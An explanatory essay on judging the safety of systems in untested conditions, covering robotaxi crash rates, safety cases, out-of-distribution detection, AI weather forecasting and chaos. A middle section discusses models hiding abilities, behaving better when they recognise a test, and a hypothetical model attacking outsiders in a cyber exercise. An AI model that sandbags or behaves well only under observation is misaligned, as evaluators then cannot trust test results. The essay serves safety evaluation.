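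For more frequent events, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance can noticeably affect a count that small, and the long-run average for that distance could be nearly 9, which is still far below 58. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

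These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds 68% fewer of them than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

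In Austin, the cars in the IIHS study crashed 4% more often than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag adds that this figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially. Waymo has since covered 21 million miles in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles compared with 3.25 for human drivers. The two sources count different kinds of crash, but the early result was probably noise, and anyone who had used the Phoenix record to predict a good record in Austin would have been right.

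This doesn't make the next prediction safe. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them, and none of its five areas gets appreciable snow. The 271.3 million miles therefore contain almost no information about r(snow), the figure our imaginary taxi firm lacked. They also pool many versions of the software. Strigini pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that the RAND calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Other robotaxi firms don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

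### When a small share of use is new

Test results can limit how much risk untested conditions could add, as long as the trials were a random sample of real use. Suppose a self-driving taxi made 30,000 randomly sampled trips and never encountered a funeral procession at night in the rain. By the 3/n rule, such trips probably make up less than 1 in 10,000 of the total. If so, they would add less than 1 in 10,000 to the taxi's overall collision rate even if it crashed on every one. If the 30,000 trips were also free of collisions, the same rule implies that the overall collision rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, and that bound already includes collisions in rare conditions the sample missed.

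Tests can support a failure rate only if they are a random sample. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system haphazardly does not provide one, because the tests must match the real mix of use. Engineers also run tests that deliberately look for failures. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models to invent difficult layouts of obstacles for a simulated robot, run the simulation, and produce more layouts like the ones that caused problems. This is a good way to find faults, but passing a thousand hard cases in simulation doesn't support a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 on the street, because those cases aren't a random sample of what happens there.

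The reasoning from a random sample fails when the mix changes. Let e be the share of use that is new, p the failure rate in the old conditions and q the unknown failure rate in the new ones. The overall failure rate is

(1 − e) · p + e · q.

Take p as 1 in 10,000 and e as 1%. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate could be as follows:

| Failure rate in the new 1% of use | Overall failures per 10,000 uses |
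|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as before | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2 |
| 1 in 10 | about 11 |
| every time | about 101 |

Only the last bound, about 1 in 100, holds without further assumptions, and it is a hundred times the tested rate. Even if a billion more tests of the old kind brought p down to practically zero, the bound would still be about 1 in 100, because nearly all of it comes from e.

A few tests in the new conditions help a great deal. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean trials there would lower the upper bound on q to about 1 in 100 and the bound on the overall rate to about 2 in 10,000. The firm can also reduce e, for instance by keeping its taxis off the road when snow is forecast. Both remedies require the firm to know which conditions are new. If cyclists have started cutting in front of the cars and nobody has noticed, the firm can't work out e or test how the cars respond.

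### What makes extrapolation possible

To set a tighter limit on q without testing in the new conditions, engineers need a further assumption that connects those conditions to the tested ones.

One could assume that failure rates change smoothly. Suppose the taxi has 5 collisions per 10 million km in rain of 10 mm an hour, and each extra millimetre adds at most 1. The rate at 15 mm is then at most 10. The limit on the increase per millimetre is hard to justify, though. Tests in lighter rain can suggest it, but they don't show that it still holds once the gutters overflow. Assuming smooth change is more clearly risky for temperature, because a wet road behaves much the same at 6 °C as at 3 °C but very differently at −1 °C.

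Knowing the mechanism can let engineers make such a jump. A car travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of about v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, with μ at 0.7, the distance is 14 metres. On ice, μ may be 0.1, and the same formula gives 98 metres. An engineer can work this out without taking the taxi onto ice, because the physics is the same and only μ has changed. But the formula doesn't predict whether the camera software will detect a pedestrian in falling snow, and nobody has a comparably good equation for that.

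The last option is to know how the new mix relates to the old one. If the rate in each condition stays the same, and no condition is more than k times as common in the new mix as in the old, the overall rate can't rise by more than a factor of k, because no term in the sum of P(c) · r(c) grows by more than that factor. When the taxi firm expanded to the city with 40% rain instead of 10%, k was 4. The old rate of 1.4 collisions per 10 million km could have risen to 5.6 at most, and the actual figure was 2.6. The firm could have calculated this limit without knowing the separate rates for rain and dry roads. But if a condition was absent from the old mix, as snow was, k is infinite and this method gives no limit.

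None of these assumptions comes from the test results, so someone has to argue for them from physics, maps, weather records or experience with similar systems, in a way that others can check.

### Safety cases and what defeats them

The place for such an argument is the safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three components. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the taxi will have fewer than 3 serious collisions per 10 million km in the new city". Evidence consists of things that establish facts, such as test results and crash records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, and the taxi firm might divide its claim like this:

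1. In the old city, the taxi had 1 collision per 10 million km on dry roads and 5 in rain.
2. In the new city, 60% of driving will be on dry roads and 40% in rain.
3. The taxi's rates on dry roads and in rain will be the same in both cities.
4. The taxi will not carry passengers in snow.

The old tests directly support only the first claim. The third contains the extrapolation, and writing it down lets a critic ask about steeper hills, older road markings or a different kind of tram. If all four claims hold, the rate is 2.6, just inside the limit.

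A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It can undermine the evidence, as when an auditor finds crashes that the firm never logged. It can also break the link between evidence and claim without showing that either is false. If the firm updated the software in March, the crash records from February are still accurate, but they describe the old software. Or it can contradict a claim directly, as when a taxi carrying a passenger ends up in a snowdrift. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, which means roughly that its developers have looked for such doubts and answered every one that could change the conclusion. They still expect the case to be tested in use. Airlines, for example, must report incidents promptly, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet when an incident shows that an assumption was wrong.

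Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems are hard to fit into this scheme. A traditional safety case depends on engineers who can write a precise specification, list the hazards and then keep the design fixed. The developers of a large AI model discover many of its abilities only after training it. If a firm builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, and the firm can then no longer claim that the system it tested is the one in use.

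### Arguing from what a model cannot do

The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is structured much like a safety case. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and makes eight main claims, some with supporting claims. One supporting claim is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, as experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests. This extrapolates from older models to newer ones and assumes that the change between them is smooth. Anthropic lists among the limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make the extrapolation unsound.

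Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. But they were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

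An argument from limited capability has an advantage outside the tested range because testers can't try a model in every situation that might bring out bad behaviour. If the model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, its behaviour in those situations matters less. Similarly, nobody needs to test a toy car on every street, because it is too light and slow to kill anyone.

Such an argument can fail in two obvious ways. The model may be more capable than it appeared in the tests, for instance because it held back, and Anthropic names hidden abilities as another limitation of its report. The next model may also be more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that models speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly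 have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A conclusion that depends on limited capability may therefore not hold for long.

The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed none. Their review is a useful check on the reasoning, but it adds no new tests of the models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. If it has, a high score shows that p in the formula above is low but leaves q unknown.

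### When a model can recognise a test

A model's behaviour during a test can itself be hard to interpret. In an invented example, testers run a cybersecurity exercise meant to involve only practice targets, but the model reaches the open internet and attacks a company that has no part in it.

One such attack would disprove the claim that the model would not attack outsiders, which many clean runs had supported only weakly. It would also disprove the assumption that the test would affect only its own targets.

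A charitable explanation is that the model thought the company was another practice target and that no real people could get hurt. The testers could check this by repeating the exercise in a sealed network and telling the model that the targets were real. If it attacked just as often, that would count against this explanation but not rule it out, since the model might not believe them. The testers could also ask it separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If it said yes and still attacked, a safety case that relied on its answers to moral questions would predict its conduct poorly.

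If the developer's next model attacks less often in the same exercise, but its output more often mentions that it is being tested, the lower rate may mean that the model is better behaved in general, or that it behaves better when it detects a test. In the second case, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. An earlier example is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them.

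Test results could be much weaker evidence about real use if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model goes through 3,000 test runs without doing anything harmful. The 3/n rule puts its rate of harmful behaviour below 1 in 1,000. But if it recognised 90% of the runs as tests, and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere, only the other 300 runs are informative about real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the runs provide no bound, and neither would another million of the same kind.

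Testers also have no reliable way to measure that 90%. A model can say it is being tested without acting any differently, and it can presumably recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, though a test that involves real targets can cause harm. They can also vary the signs of a test to see whether behaviour changes, or monitor models in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. A formal proof would avoid the problem because it covers every case within a mathematical model of the system, but nobody can yet write down what such a proof would have to show about a system like Claude.

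## How learned systems behave in new conditions, and whether they notice

Anyone who predicts how a system will behave in untested conditions has to assume that something carries over from the tested ones. For learned systems, researchers can check this assumption by keeping some conditions out of the training data and then testing the system in them. These experiments measure robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Their results differ widely, partly because researchers change different things.

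### What a claim of robustness has to state

Let s(c) be a system's success rate in condition c, and d(c) the size of the difference between c and the conditions it was trained in. The system is robust to changes of up to size D, at level t, if

s(c) ≥ t for every c with d(c) ≤ D.

A claim of robustness has to specify the kind of change, how large the change can be, and how success is measured. Many published figures are averages over a set of changes. These support a weaker claim, because the average can be good even if the system nearly always fails in some conditions.

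A robot arm's success rate can depend heavily on the test conditions, so a seller could truthfully quote very different figures for the same system. *ViewDreamer* (2026) compares two policies, the programs that choose an arm's movements. Both succeed about 98.5% of the time in scenes like those in their training. Across 10,030 variations in camera position, lighting, layout and other features, the first succeeds 70.0% of the time and the second 74.9%. When the camera moves more than 30 degrees around the scene, the rates are 24.6% and 44.1%.

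Generalist robot policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Designing a policy for varying camera set-ups can reduce its sensitivity to viewpoint. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), performance at unfamiliar camera positions fell by 16 percentage points for one widely used policy, but by only 0.81 points for a policy designed this way.

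Conditions can change in three ways. A small perturbation, such as a speck of dirt on the taxi's lens, barely changes the input. A changed mix, such as more rain, affects only how often familiar situations occur. A situation with no precedent, such as the taxi's first snowfall, is absent from the training data. Writers on machine learning often group the last two together. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define "covariate shift" as a change in how often inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. This is a changed mix if the training data included a few night images, and a situation with no precedent if it included none.

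### Losing a skill and keeping the wrong aim

A system in new conditions can lose its competence, as when the taxi can no longer find its lane under snow. It can also stay competent but pursue the wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training software agents on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Heading for either one had earned the same reward in training, so nobody could have told from scores on those levels which of the two the agents had learned to do.

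A taxi might similarly learn to stop whenever the car ahead stops, because in training this was nearly always correct. If the car ahead parked on a level crossing, the taxi would stop smoothly behind it, on the railway line. Engineers who monitor only how well the taxi steers and brakes would see nothing wrong. Most experiments on new conditions, including the weather experiments described next, measure a system's competence and reveal little about its aims.

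### Forecasting cyclones stronger than any in the data

Weather suits such experiments because the records are long and the outcomes are clear. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI model trained only on weaker storms could forecast the most violent ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example.

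They used FourCastNet, which takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. The researchers made five versions of this training set:

- the full data
- the data without any moment at which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5
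- the data without a random quarter, but with all the strong cyclones kept
- the data without the strong cyclones of the Western Pacific
- the data without those of the North Atlantic

They trained five models on each set, from different random starting values, for a total of 25. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

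The models trained on the full data and those trained without a random quarter of it both followed the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. This shows that having less data was not itself the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones failed. Their storms strengthened for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa, and then almost stopped. When the researchers started the forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

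Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, but the models trained without strong cyclones forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated a problem. The usual scores didn't reveal it either, because these models did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in that ocean, they did about as well as the models trained on the full data. They apparently applied what they had learned about strong cyclones elsewhere to the Western Pacific, even though their inputs contain information about location.

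All the training sets included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the test cyclones. These did not help, probably because such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. A test engineer who compared only the pressures would have wrongly concluded that the training data covered Category 5 storms.

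A real flood supports the same explanation. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than the old maximum. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers call learning from such events "translocation". They found no evidence of "extrapolation" from weaker local events. They did not retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

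### Record heat and the problem of scoring it

The FourCastNet experiment tested an early model on one kind of storm, so it cannot settle how AI models handle extremes in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined heat, cold and wind records, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counted separately for each place and time. Leading AI models mostly beat the main European physics-based forecast on ordinary days. On records, the physics-based forecast was better at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

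Two groups replied in October 2026 that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in that study each produce a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a place has a record of 42 °C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 41. If the temperature reaches 44, that forecast misses the new record and is three degrees too low, even though the model may have represented the odds perfectly. The physics-based forecast simulates one possible future, which will sometimes be the hot one. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even a perfect forecast of the average will fall further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes.

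The result reverses in a fairer test, which uses models that produce many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such AI models with the European physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI models. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

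Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI models on the same year and also found an advantage for heat and cold, but mixed results for wind. Much of the advantage for heat came from fewer false alarms. The data contained only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. On those cases, one of the best AI models did 17.9% worse than the physics-based ensemble by one measure.

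Newer models have become better at locating cyclones, which older ones already did well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best AI model located storms better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it still underestimated their strongest winds. Another model learned from a historical database of cyclones as well as global weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of strength, path and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later.

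These results refute the broad claim that AI models cannot forecast record weather. They do not contradict the cyclone experiment, because none of the later studies removed all the similar strong events from the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather from other places in a model's training data, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere can occur without breaking any record.

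### Software agents in changed surroundings

Language models that act as agents can often investigate a new situation before committing to a course of action. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this on tasks carried out by typing commands on a computer. They took a task that a model had solved and changed something its solution relied on. For example, they might make the folder where the agent had saved its work read-only. The instructions and scoring stayed the same, the task was still solvable, and nobody told the agent about the change.

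Seven models attempted each task five times. On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, they succeeded this often:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

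GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but worse once something changed. The size of the drop is weak evidence of how much ordinary software updates would affect either agent, because the researchers kept only changes that made the original solution fail.

The models often had more trouble adapting to the change than noticing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models tended to repeat what had just failed. When the researchers stated the change in the instructions, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance.

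Training on changed surroundings also helped. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 tasks, and another with changed tasks in place of half of them. The second copy succeeded on 27.6% of new changed tasks, compared with 11.1% for the first, and did almost as well on unchanged ones. But training in one setting can make an agent worse in another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training mostly helped agents in unfamiliar settings, but after models trained in a simple simulated world called BabyAI, their score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25 because they failed to use the valid actions correctly.

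The strongest evidence that models can handle unfamiliar surroundings comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on games withheld from the public rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists 81.17% for an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, so results like these measure the whole system and not only the model.

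A player can lose a life in these games and try again, and much of the skill they test is experimenting well. A driverless taxi on ice for the first time can't safely learn how it handles by trial and error. It has to recognise that the conditions are new before it acts, and that ability is separate from experimenting well.

### Methods of detecting novelty

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise inputs unlike those a system learned from. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the car's design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a third sign that the training data covered properly. An out-of-distribution detector that compares inputs with the training data has little chance of catching this last case, because the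 data already includes that sign.

The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each category it was trained on, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold. But these probabilities have to add up to 1. A classifier trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide the probability among those three even when the image shows a moose, and it may well assign 98% to "cyclist".

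Other detectors compare the list of numbers a network computes for a new image with the lists for its training images, and measure how far apart they are. This fails if the network has learned to discard the feature that makes the new image different. Density methods instead train a separate model to estimate how probable each input is. These can also fail badly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

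Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting values and treat disagreement among them as a sign that conditions are new. This method can fail when the networks learn from the same data, because they all share its gaps. In the cyclone experiment, the five models trained without strong cyclones made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, and all of them predicted that the storm would weaken at first.

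### When detection cannot be learned

Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm that sees only familiar data is guaranteed to come as close as we like to the best available detector, whatever the familiar and novel inputs are, even with unlimited data. This limit applies to essentially any useful family of detectors.

Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number and familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one world, novel inputs lie between 2 and 3, so the best detector lets through everything from 0 to 1. In another world, half of all inputs are novel and lie between 0.5 and 1. Two-thirds of the inputs in that range are then novel, so the best detector flags everything in that range. The training data contain only familiar inputs and look the same in both worlds, so an algorithm trained on them can't approach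 the best detector in both.

The problem is especially easy to see when familiar and novel inputs overlap, but it can remain when they don't. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has limited flexibility, detection is still unlearnable under fairly mild conditions. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when the two kinds of input never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector can take any form. The theorem shows that a detector's success depends on what the novel inputs are like, which familiar data alone isn't enough to determine. Engineers can provide some of this information by training the detector with examples of novel inputs, and it may then work well on inputs that resemble those examples.

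### Novel inputs and dangerous ones

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably identify danger. A bus painted like a watermelon is new to the taxi but harmless, while a child running out between parked cars is dangerous even though the training data probably contain many such scenes. Black ice is both new to the taxi and dangerous, but it looks to a camera like an ordinary wet road, so a thermometer would be more useful than a detector that examines only images, which would probably raise no alarm.

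Rarity causes a further problem. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 99% of novel inputs but also raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 in 100. If the taxi checked ten images a second, it would average one false alarm every ten seconds. A car that braked at each would be unusable, and a person watching the alarms would soon ignore them.

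Reducing false alarms helps much more than detecting more novel inputs, because catching all 100 would add only one real alarm. If engineers require two such detectors to agree, and the detectors make mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms remain and the false ones fall to about 100, so roughly half of the alarms are real. However, detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain will usually be smaller.

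Alarms are more informative in bulk. Let e be the share of inputs that are novel. The share that set off the detector is then

a = 0.99e + 0.01(1 − e), so e = (a − 0.01) / 0.98.

If alarms rise from 1% of inputs to 5.9% one morning, about 5% of inputs are probably novel, and something in the city has changed. The firm can use this figure to estimate how much risk the new conditions add. About 84% of alarms are real at this higher rate, so each one is also more believable than before. Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case for a system in a changing environment must include this kind of monitoring and a record of every sign that the safety case's assumptions have failed.

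Detection can also support a direct argument about risk. If the car had a harmless response to every alarm, only the novel inputs that the detector missed could cause trouble. Those are 1 in a million inputs, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all novel inputs. The response would also have to be mild enough to use on every false alarm. Slowing down a little might qualify, but stopping in traffic would not.

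The weak point of this argument is the 99% figure. Engineers measure how well the detector recognises novel inputs they have collected, such as photographs of snow, fallen trees and escaped horses. Fang and colleagues' theorem implies that they can't use familiar data to show that it will do as well on kinds of novelty nobody has collected. In a cautious safety case, they would therefore claim 99% only for the kinds they tried and assume a lower figure for the rest.

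## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Much of the uncertainty about untested conditions comes from ignorance, which engineers can reduce by running more tests or learning how a system works. Chaos can limit prediction even when engineers know every rule a system follows and have watched it a thousand times in the same conditions. They may still be unable to predict what it will do a minute from now, because they never know its present state exactly and small errors in what they know quickly become large ones.

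### What counts as chaos

Chaos is deterministic, bounded behaviour in which small differences grow exponentially. One of the simplest chaotic systems repeatedly multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the digit in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.371846…, it gives 0.71846…, then 0.1846…, and so on. Two starting numbers that agree to six decimal places agree to only one place after five steps, and after six they may differ in every digit.

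This rule involves no chance, so the same starting number always produces the same sequence. This distinguishes chaos from randomness, but the two can still be hard to tell apart in a recording. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) explains that when engineers break a signal down by frequency, a regular vibration shows up as sharp peaks, while chaos and random noise both produce a broad band.

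Simple systems can be chaotic too. The multiply-by-ten rule is chaotic, though it uses one number and hardly any arithmetic, while a mechanical clock has dozens of parts and is predictable.

A chaotic system must be bounded as well as unstable. If we multiply by ten at each step without dropping the digits before the decimal point, the error grows tenfold each time, but so does the number. Someone who knows the starting number to within 1% can therefore forecast every later number to within 1%. This system is unstable, but it isn't chaotic because the number can grow without limit. In the chaotic version, the number stays between 0 and 1, so the error soon becomes as large as the whole range and the forecast is useless.

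### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states of a system separate or converge. If two states start a distance d₀ apart and are a distance dₜ apart at time t, then

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(d₀→0) (1/t) · ln(dₜ / d₀).

The definition first takes the limit as the starting difference shrinks to zero, because no difference can grow forever in a bounded system. If λ is positive, nearby states separate, and if it is negative, they converge and the effects of a small disturbance die away. Under the multiply-by-ten rule, differences grow tenfold at each step, so λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per step.

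The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no longer accurate enough to use. Suppose the initial error is δ and the user can tolerate an error of Δ. The error reaches Δ when δ · e^(λT) = Δ, which gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ / δ).

The horizon for the multiply-by-ten rule is 5 steps if the initial error is one millionth and the tolerated error is one tenth. Because of the logarithm, making the initial error ten times smaller always adds the same amount of time, ln 10 / λ. The formula assumes a perfect model of the system, and a flawed model shortens the horizon.

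Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity to initial conditions in 1963 in a model of atmospheric convection with only three variables. The same sensitivity currently limits weather forecasts to about two weeks, even when the initial data are excellent.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the prediction horizon for a ball bouncing between three round disks near the top of a pinball table. Heninger assumes that the table is flat and frictionless and that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm.

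1. Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance x. The ball then hits a slightly different part of the curved disk, where the angle of the surface differs by at least x/R.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2x/R.
3. The ball travels at least a distance L before it hits the next disk. By then its path is off by at least 2Lx/R, which is 5x.

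The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If the initial error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, after 12 bounces it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit a disk in the centre could miss it.

The horizon formula shows how little is gained from better measurements:

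| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.1 μm | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nm, about one atom | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it but adds only about four bounces. Nobody can continue the table much further, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Twelve bounces is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the error grows only fivefold with each bounce. That is the minimum, and a ball that hits a disk off-centre is harder to predict. More computing power wouldn't help, since the geometry is already easy to calculate.

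### Chaos in learned controllers

A learned controller can make a system chaotic that wasn't chaotic before. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) demonstrated this in an early study of seven simulated tasks. The three simpler tasks were moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole upright. The other four were making a two-legged figure stand, walk or run, and making a cheetah run. Young and Pugeault trained controllers with three methods (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) and also ran each system without a controller. They then changed the starting states by 0.0001 and tracked how the differences developed over 1,000 steps.

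Without a controller, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so small differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially. This has little practical value, because an uncontrolled walker presumably collapses. With SAC or TD3, the exponent was negative in the three simpler tasks, so small disturbances died away. With Dreamer V3, it was slightly positive even in those tasks. In the four harder tasks, it was positive with all three methods.

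Young and Pugeault classify this motion as chaotic rather than merely unstable because the sum of the exponents was negative. A system has one exponent for each of its dimensions, and a negative sum means that a small cloud of starting states shrinks in volume even as it stretches in some direction. A negative sum doesn't prove that the motion is bounded. If one variable doubles at each step and another shrinks to a quarter of its value, the sum is negative but the first variable still grows without limit. In the simulations, though, the motion stayed within a bounded region.

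In the simpler tasks, rewards were stable even when Dreamer V3's movements were mildly chaotic, but in the harder ones, a tiny change at the start could turn a good run into a poor one. For example, when Young and Pugeault changed the angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, its movements differed significantly after 50 steps. A controller with a good average score can therefore do badly from a starting state almost identical to one where it did well.

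Testers cannot safely assume that the result of a single run of a chaotic system changes smoothly between tested conditions. The average over many runs may still change smoothly, so a test programme should repeat each condition with small variations and not rely on one success.

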